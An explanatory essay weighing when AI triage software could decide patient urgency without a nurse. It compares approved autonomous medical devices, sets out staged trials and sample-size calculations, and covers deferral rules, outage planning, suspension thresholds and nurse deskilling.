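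The Groves Medical Centre, a general practice in New Malden, introduced Smart Triage in October 2023. An independent evaluation funded by the NHS found that the wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three and that same-day appointments fell by 69% (Griffiths, 2024, *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*). Patients booked 82% of their Smart Triage appointments immediately after the online assessment, according to Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health*.

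Shorter waits are a benefit, but they don't show how many urgent patients the software gave too low a priority. A large fall in same-day appointments could mean that fewer people needed one, or that some who did had to wait. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, a study that a University of Manchester team has registered with ISRCTN, asks whether AI triage reduces delays in urgent primary care.

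General practice also gives patients more chances to correct an error. Someone with a cough who gets an appointment for Thursday can phone again on Tuesday if the cough worsens. This protects patients who recognise that they are getting worse, but not those who feel only slightly unwell while developing sepsis.

### Shocking a heart

The automated external defibrillator (AED) has made life-or-death decisions without a clinician for decades. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed. The machine reads the heart's rhythm and decides whether a shock might restore a normal heartbeat. On most models the bystander presses the button, but the button works only if the machine has decided that a shock might help. Fully automatic models give the shock themselves after a warning.

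In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended that manufacturers test automated external defibrillators on at least 200 recordings of ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop. The devices should detect more than 90% of these and withhold a shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms. The target for normal rhythms is stricter because an unnecessary shock can stop a healthy heart, whereas triage usually puts more weight on avoiding missed cases. If the defibrillator misses a dangerous rhythm, it checks again about two minutes later, and the bystander continues chest compressions in the meantime.

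Researchers have also tested whether defibrillators improve survival. In a large North American trial published in 2004, volunteers in some places learned only CPR, while those elsewhere also had defibrillators. There were 15 survivors among 107 cardiac arrests in the CPR-only group and 30 among 128 in the group with defibrillators. Defibrillators are now routine in public places, and American regulators review them under their strictest approval process.

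### Eyes, skin and chest X-rays

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the pictures.

Its main trial, published by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. The software identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The FDA authorised the software that April. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it, but the researchers had set the accuracy targets in advance.

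The software therefore misses about one affected patient in eight. The FDA could accept this because the disease usually develops slowly and a negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the software as LumineticsCore. It has accepted liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as directed, and carries insurance for that liability. American insurers have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021.

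DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, examines magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. NHS hospitals use it for patients whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. It can clear a harmless lesion without a dermatologist's review and send anything suspicious to a specialist. In 2025 NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, recommended it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin.

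DERM's false alarms are easier to count than its misses, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious lesion is cancer, but doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless. The main safeguards are referring anything doubtful and advising patients to return if the lesion changes.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it rates them normal with high confidence. It received European certification in 2022. A Danish study published in *Radiology* in 2023 tested it on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and would have reported 120 of the 429 normal ones by itself. Radiologists would still have had to read the other 92% of the X-rays.

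ChestLink avoids most misses by leaving most cases to radiologists. This is easy in a radiology department, where an X-ray can go back into the ordinary queue. However, the Danish study used old images, so it did not measure what happens to patients when no radiologist reads their reports.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions. The software asks about the patient's condition and medicines, then decides whether to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioids and other controlled drugs.

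The state did not require a trial like IDx-DR's before the pilot began. Doctronic reported that its treatment plans had matched clinicians' in more than 99% of 500 urgent care cases, but choosing a treatment for a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription. Physicians therefore check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software can renew that class alone. The software passes uncertain cases to a physician, and the company has insurance that covers the software's decisions.

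Gizmodo mentioned in its report on the ChatGPT Health study that AI tools could now renew prescriptions in Utah. This pilot is a closer precedent for learning about a tool's safety while it is in use than for proving it safe beforehand. Physicians' early checks should expose common harmful errors, but they cover only 250 cases, too few to rule out rare ones.

### What emergency triage lacks

The table compares these decisions with autonomous triage at a hospital entrance.

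| | Breadth of the task | Checkable right answer | Safe default | Time to catch an error | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | One heart rhythm at a time | Yes, experts can read the same tracing | Give no shock and continue CPR | About two minutes | Maker, if the device is defective |
| IDx-DR | One eye disease | Yes, from detailed eye images | Refer to an eye specialist | Usually months | Maker, when clinics use it as directed |
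| DERM | Lesions that may be skin cancer | Yes, if someone takes a biopsy | Refer to a dermatologist | Weeks or months | Hospital, maker or both |
| ChestLink | Whether one X-ray is normal | Mostly, from expert readings | Leave it for a radiologist | Hours to months | Hospital, maker or both |
| Utah renewals | Listed medicines already prescribed | Partly, from records and physicians' checks | Pass it to a physician | Days to months | Company, through its insurance |
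| Emergency triage | Any complaint at any age | No agreed standard | Escalate, but only if there is spare capacity | Minutes to hours | Usually the hospital |

An automated defibrillator decides alone whether to give a shock. It has less time than a triage nurse and its mistakes can be fatal, so speed and danger alone don't explain why triage is different. The defibrillator makes that one decision from one signal, the heart's rhythm, and experts can later check whether it was right. Triage software has to recognise a heart attack, a twisted bowel and a suicidal teenager, sometimes from a few words typed by the patient.

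Triage software also has no easy way to err on the side of caution. A wrong referral from IDx-DR sends someone on an unnecessary trip to a specialist, whereas wrongly escalating a patient in a full emergency department makes another patient wait longer for a bed. The software could pass doubtful cases to a nurse, as ChestLink does with radiologists, but the hospital would then still need the nurse.

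An error rate that is acceptable for one task can be unacceptable for another. In the earlier example of 10,000 arrivals with 300 critical patients, software as sensitive as IDx-DR would miss 38 of them, far fewer than the 102 nurses would miss at the rate in the Kaiser study. But these misses can be more dangerous than missing early eye disease, because a patient in septic shock may die within hours, while someone with early eye disease is tested again in a year.

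It also matters what care patients would get without the machine. A bystander without a defibrillator can't shock a heart, and many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations. In both cases the machine provides care that was missing. At a staffed emergency department, a nurse already triages every patient, so software that acts alone has to outperform the nurse or free the nurse for more useful work. It doesn't have to meet that standard at a disaster scene that no medic can enter.

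One way to make triage more like the approved devices is to give the software a narrower task. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage level. The best ones agreed with an existing algorithm on only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. They were more promising when they only had to recognise an emergency early, from the patient's main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With a 5% error margin, the best model could classify about half of the users as having an emergency or not, and the rest would continue with the full set of questions. Bontrup recommends using such models to shorten symptom assessments but not to replace existing triage software.

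## What would have to be shown before the human could leave?

Before a hospital stops requiring a nurse to approve each triage level, a randomised trial should show that patients do at least as well when the software acts alone as when nurses use it as an aid. The hospital also needs legal permission, a party that has agreed to pay for errors, a quick way to detect failures and enough skilled nurses to take over. A hospital could allow limited autonomy sooner, for decisions where mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct.

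### Five stages

| Stage | Whose decision takes effect | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The nurse's | Whether the software would recognise this hospital's critical patients | How staff would react to it |
| Decision support | The nurse's, after she sees the software's | Whether nurses do better with the software | Whether the software is safe without them |
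| Randomised comparison | The nurse's or the software's, by chance | Whether letting the software act alone changes delays and harm | Very rare failures |
| Limited autonomy under supervision | The software's, for some patients | Whether the results last in ordinary use | Whether they hold for other patients |
| Wider autonomy | The software's, for most patients | How often very rare failures happen | The effect of the next update or change in patients |

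Several frameworks also call for testing medical AI in stages. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) adapts the phases of drug trials. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) starts with safety and efficacy, then compares the AI with existing practice. Each step also has reporting guidelines. DECIDE-AI, which 151 experts helped to write according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, covers small early trials. For larger trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the plans and CONSORT-AI covers the results.

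None of the frameworks that discuss autonomy comes close to removing the clinician. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) keeps clinicians in control through all four of its phases. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would give AI more authority as evidence accumulates, but only for clearly defined uses and under continued supervision. *ClinGuard* (2026) allows AI to act independently only on low-risk administrative tasks. A hospital that wanted autonomous triage would have to design the last stages of the move to autonomy largely by itself.

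### What researchers are testing now

A silent trial is the safest way to find out whether software works with a hospital's own patients and records, but there is no standard method for running one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* provides a useful model, in which British radiologists ran their software without showing anyone its output, then used the results to prepare the safety documents that the NHS requires.

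A silent trial of triage also needs a trustworthy judgment of each patient's correct triage level. The Swiss RemEDy project may provide one. Sibilio and colleagues planned to begin observing patients in October 2026, using experts with at least five years' triage experience, and to run a first AI model during the same study. They estimate they need at least 2,152 patients. If 3% of them are critical, that is about 65 patients, which is enough to test the method but too few to measure rare misses.

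TriageGO and KATE have reached the decision-support stage, but good randomised evidence for AI triage is scarce. The largest study that claims to randomise patients is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026). It covers 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital, divided equally between the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester system and Infermedica software that advised the nurse. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the software than with the Manchester system.

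That result is hard to believe. The study excluded patients who were unstable or needed immediate life-saving treatment, but the published margin of error is narrow enough to imply more than 400 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups compared. Boğa also calls the study observational, and the ethics committee approved it as an analysis of routine data seven months after the last visit. Even if the result were right, it would not show that the software could act alone, because nurses made the decisions.

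Other claims of randomisation also need checking. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* cites a Korean review of seven prospective studies of AI triage and labels five of them randomised. Abdalhalim and colleagues, who reviewed what appear to be mostly the same studies, describe them as observational, cross-sectional or development work.

Trials of autonomous systems exist elsewhere in medicine. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 8,532 registered AI trials and counted 184 of semi-autonomous systems. In 125 of these, the system controls blood glucose in people with diabetes, and in most of the others it controls anaesthesia, breathing or blood pressure. One trial compares experienced anaesthesiologists with software that sets the dose of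 a sedative by itself. These systems get constant feedback from a measurement such as glucose, whereas triage software may never get feedback showing that it was wrong.

Rokach names no trial of autonomous emergency triage. The closest example is an ambulance trial of a headset that records brain activity, with software that tries to distinguish strokes from conditions that resemble them. Its results could affect which hospital an ambulance goes to. The typical AI trial enrols only 193 people, and at an emergency department about six of them would be critical patients.

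### How many patients a trial would need

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. The following calculation is illustrative.

Before they had TriageGO, nurses in the three American departments missed 21.2% of critical patients. Suppose that software acting alone misses the same share, and that the hospital will accept it if the trial can rule out a miss rate more than 2 percentage points higher. If *p* is the miss rate and *d* is the margin, each arm of the trial needs

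*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

critical patients. The 1.96 limits the chance of accepting software that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of accepting software that is as good as the nurses. With *p* = 0.212 and *d* = 0.02, each arm needs about 8,800 critical patients. If 3% of arrivals are critical, that means about 290,000 arrivals per arm, or 585,000 in total.

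A department with 200 arrivals a day would need eight years to reach that number. The 21 Kaiser hospitals together see about a million adults a year, so they could reach it in about seven months.

A trial of clearly better software could be far smaller. If the software missed only 15% of critical patients, about 460 per arm would be enough to pass the same test, and about 800 to show that it was better than the nurses. These numbers are for average performance, and ruling out the rarest and worst errors takes many more patients, by the rule of three.

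Patients share a queue, so randomising them individually would distort the result. If the software wrongly moves one patient up, another in the nurses' arm may wait longer. The hospital could randomise whole days instead, but the trial would need more patients because those who arrive on the same day tend to have similar waits. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of critical patients in each randomised group and *r* is the correlation between their results. With six critical patients a day and a correlation of 0.01, the trial needs 5% more patients than if it randomised individuals. At the same correlation, randomising whole hospitals with 600 critical patients each would take about seven times as many as randomising individuals.

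### What a paired design saves and misses

In a paired design, a nurse and the software assess the same patients. Only the critical patients whom one recognises and the other misses help show which is better, so the trial can be smaller.

| Design, with a margin of 2 percentage points | Critical patients | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate arms | 17,600 | 585,000 |
| Paired, if nurse and software make unrelated errors | 8,800 | 290,000 |
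| Paired, if each catches 5% of critical patients that the other misses | 2,600 | 88,000 |

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a paired study in Riyadh. A physician triaged each patient, and a research assistant entered the patient's details into ChatGPT. When the physician and ChatGPT disagreed, a consultant assessed the patient without knowing either answer. This design saves the consultant's time, but it misses cases where the physician and ChatGPT make the same mistake.

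A paired study also can't measure the effects of autonomy, because staff act only on the nurse's level. It can't show whether the software would slow the queue, or whether a passing doctor would notice a sick patient whom the software had put at level 4. The nurse may also get no credit for recognising a sick patient if prompt treatment prevented the outcome that would have counted as critical.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional randomised trials suit AI badly, because they can take years and the software may have changed by the end. This objection is weaker for triage, since hospitals learn most outcomes within days and a large group of them could finish a trial in months.

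Updates are still a problem, because a hospital can't repeat the whole trial for each one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* proposes reusing data from patients for whom the old and new versions make the same prediction. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this reduced enrolment by 46.6%. It would probably work less well for triage, because a different decision about one patient also changes how long others wait.

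### Limiting what the software may do alone

A hospital could let software raise a patient's urgency but not lower it. If the nurse chooses level 4 and the software finds a high risk, the patient moves up at once. If the nurse chooses level 2 and the software proposes level 4, the patient stays at level 2 unless the nurse agrees to the change. This protects patients from the software's most dangerous mistake, which is wrongly lowering their urgency. But in a full department, moving one patient up pushes others back, so the hospital should also limit how many patients the software can move up each hour.

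Software could also reassess people while they wait, but frequent rechecks can mark so many patients as urgent that urgent patients wait longer. Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, simulated 368 patients at an Indian outpatient department, with a recheck every five minutes. The system moved about 111 of them from low urgency to a higher category, and the high-urgency group grew from 36 to about 178. High-urgency patients then waited 52 minutes on average, compared with one minute under fixed rules.

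The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. It gave medium-urgency patients a 3% chance of deteriorating at each check, so about half would get worse within two hours. But a system that can only raise urgency will tend to fill the top of the queue. A recheck should therefore move a patient only on new evidence, such as a fall in blood pressure.

### A deferral rule with numbers

Deferral means that the software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In the invented group of 10,000 arrivals, 300 of them critical, the software could use both the standard and the cautious cut-offs discussed earlier. It would treat patients as urgent if the standard cut-off flags them and let them wait if neither does. A nurse would assess the 1,970 patients flagged only by the cautious cut-off, 30 of whom are critical.

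The table assumes that nurses are as accurate as those in the Kaiser study, whichever patients they see.

| Who decides | Patients a nurse assesses | Critical patients missed | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses decide every case | 10,000 | 102 | 1,610 |
| Software decides every case at the standard setting | 0 | 45 | 1,940 |
| Software escalates alone, nurses assess everyone else | 7,805 | 15 | 3,230 |
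| Software decides clear cases, nurses assess uncertain ones | 1,970 | 25 | 2,260 |

Deferral misses 20 fewer critical patients than the software alone and needs a nurse for only a fifth of arrivals. But nurses may do worse than usual on the uncertain cases, which are likely to be hard for people too. If they recognised only 10 of the 30 critical patients among these cases instead of 20, the total missed would rise to 35.

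Of the 25 misses in the example, 15 are patients whom the software left waiting with high confidence. No nurse assesses them, so a rule that lets the software defer patients needs much stronger evidence than one that only lets it escalate them. A hospital could start with the escalation rule and adopt the deferral rule later.

The software must also detect when its answer is uncertain, for example because the risk score is near the cut-off or vital signs are missing. With a language model, the hospital can also run the same case several times, and a nurse should decide if the answers differ. When Heerschap and colleagues ran each of 40 cases 20 times, their prompt-based tool gave its most common ESI level in 85% of runs on average. Agreement doesn't prove the answer is right, though, because the tool with fixed rules gave the same level every time and was less accurate than the prompt-based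 one. Nurses should also triage every patient from groups in which the software does badly, such as those with sudden neurological problems.

### When the software goes down

During an outage, nurses have to triage everyone. Suppose 15 patients arrive in an hour and each assessment takes five minutes. That is 75 minutes of work, so the department needs two nurses. Under the deferral rule, only about three of the 15 would normally need a nurse. A hospital that had cut its staff to match that smaller workload would fall behind within the first hour.

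The hospital has to keep a second nurse within reach in case the software goes down, which reduces the savings from autonomy. Staff also need an up-to-date copy of the queue that works without the software. When the software restarts, it should not lower any triage level that a nurse assigned while it was down.

### Who is responsible, and what stops the system

Before the first patient arrives, the hospital and developer should agree in writing on who pays for which errors. They also need legal authority for the particular decision, such as FDA authorisation in the United States or a law that permits automated triage in the European Union.

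Once the software is in use, the hospital should track both its accuracy and what happens to patients. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate while its benefit disappears, for example because staff no longer act on its alerts. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose that hospitals create special units to monitor and update AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals actually monitor or retire their models.

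Hospitals should set the limits for suspending the software before they start using it, because managers who depend on it will be tempted to explain failures away. *ClinGuard* describes an automatic "circuit breaker" that reduces the software's autonomy and sends the remaining work to people if near-misses, delays or unfair results increase.

Suppose a hospital has six critical patients a day and its software normally misses 15% of them, or 27 of 180 in a month. The hospital decides to suspend the software if it misses 40 in a month. At its normal miss rate, the software would reach that limit by chance in fewer than one month in 100. If the miss rate doubled, it would reach the limit in about 99 months out of 100. By the end of that month it would have missed about 27 extra patients, so the hospital should also check the total each week.

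This rule can't protect small groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital sees about nine critical patients from it each month and expects to miss one or two. A doubling to about three could easily happen by chance. If twenty similar hospitals combined their results, they could apply the same limit of 40 to that group.

Incident reports should also go to the developer and to every hospital that uses the software. One missed torn aorta may be bad luck, but three in different cities within a month suggest a fault that could affect patients at all of those hospitals. The developer should then have to stop the software from deciding such cases until it finds the cause.

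### Keeping nurses able to take over

Nurses may lose the triage skills that the hospital relies on during an outage. The best-known evidence for this kind of loss is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or workload may have changed too. Nobody has shown the same effect in triage.

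Autonomous triage could weaken skills further because nurses would stop seeing most patients. Under the deferral rule they would still practise regularly, but only on uncertain cases. New nurses would see few ordinary patients and might struggle to recognise an unusual one.

A hospital could have nurses triage a random 5% of patients without seeing the urgency level the software assigned. That is 500 of every 10,000 arrivals, or about 42 hours of work at five minutes each. The hospital could then compare nurses with the software on ordinary patients, including those the software would have left waiting. For each patient in the sample, the hospital could use the more urgent of the two levels.

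Testing nurses regularly would also help. Nurses in the Istanbul study had 24 hours of training and had to score at least 90% in practical assessments before using each triage system. A hospital could run a similar test every year and suspend autonomous triage if too few nurses passed.

### Which setting could get there first?

| | Hospital entrance | Ambulance dispatch | Mass-casualty scene |
|---|---|---|---|
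| Best first decision for software | Move a patient up the queue | Choose who gets the next ambulance | Rank casualties whom no medic can reach |
| What happens without software | A nurse triages everyone | A dispatcher chooses | Nobody assesses them yet |
| Can researchers run a large trial? | Yes, in a large hospital group | Yes, across several regions | Only in exercises |
| Can staff correct a mistake? | Usually, while the patient is in the building | With difficulty, once the ambulance leaves | Yes for a ranking, rarely for an evacuation |
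| Who takes over if it fails? | Triage nurses | Dispatchers | Medics, when they arrive |

Ambulance dispatch could probably meet the conditions first, for the narrow choice that Spangler and colleagues tested in Sweden. A nurse has already assessed those patients, and dispatchers could take over at once if the software failed. Always following the software would have led to the right choice about 4 percentage points more often than dispatchers made it when they saw the software's advice. A trial to confirm a difference of that size would need about 5,800 decisions, four to five times as many as the Swedish trial collected. It should let the software's choice take effect and measure harm to patients as well as their vital signs.

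Hospitals have far more patients to study, but they also have a nurse at the desk, so removing the nurse's approval gains less. They could start by letting software raise a patient's urgency without approval. Letting it assign level 4 or 5, the least urgent levels, without approval should come last, because those patients may wait hours before anyone checks them again.

The need for autonomous triage is greatest at disaster scenes, where the evidence for it is weakest. Real incidents are too rare and chaotic for a large trial, so researchers would have to compare medics with and without robots in repeated exercises. Where no medic can enter, though, the robots' ranking need only be better than the order in which medics would otherwise reach people. That could justify autonomous ranking there before trials in the other settings are complete, as long as the software never marks a living person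 as beyond help.

### Is the bar too high or too low?

One objection is that these conditions unfairly hold software to a stricter standard than nurses. Nurses miss many critical patients, and no hospital makes them pass a trial of 585,000 arrivals before they start work. If the software is better, each year that testing delays its use harms patients it would have recognised as critical.

But hospitals can give nurses good software now, so testing delays only the extra benefit of removing the nurse's approval. That benefit may be small where a trained nurse would otherwise do triage with a good tool. The objection is much stronger where there is no trained nurse. A hospital without one should compare the software with the care its patients get now, and could reasonably accept a smaller trial followed by close monitoring. Demanding a miss rate of 0.1% would be wrong anywhere, because no triage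 nurses come close to it.

The opposite objection is that matching nurses is too low a standard. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow up to six more missed patients in every 10,000 arrivals. If a hospital compares each new version only with the last, three updates could raise the miss rate by a total of 6 points without any of them failing its test. An average can also hide a fault that affects the same kind of patient in every hospital.

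This objection justifies stricter rules. The trial should compare the software with nurses who use it, not with unaided nurses. Nurses with TriageGO missed 16.9% of critical patients, so software that missed 21.2% alone would fail. Every later version should be compared with the same standard rather than with the previous version. The hospital should accept a margin only if patients gain something in return, such as shorter waits. It should also set a separate limit for the worst errors, such as leaving a patient in septic shock at level 4 or 5.
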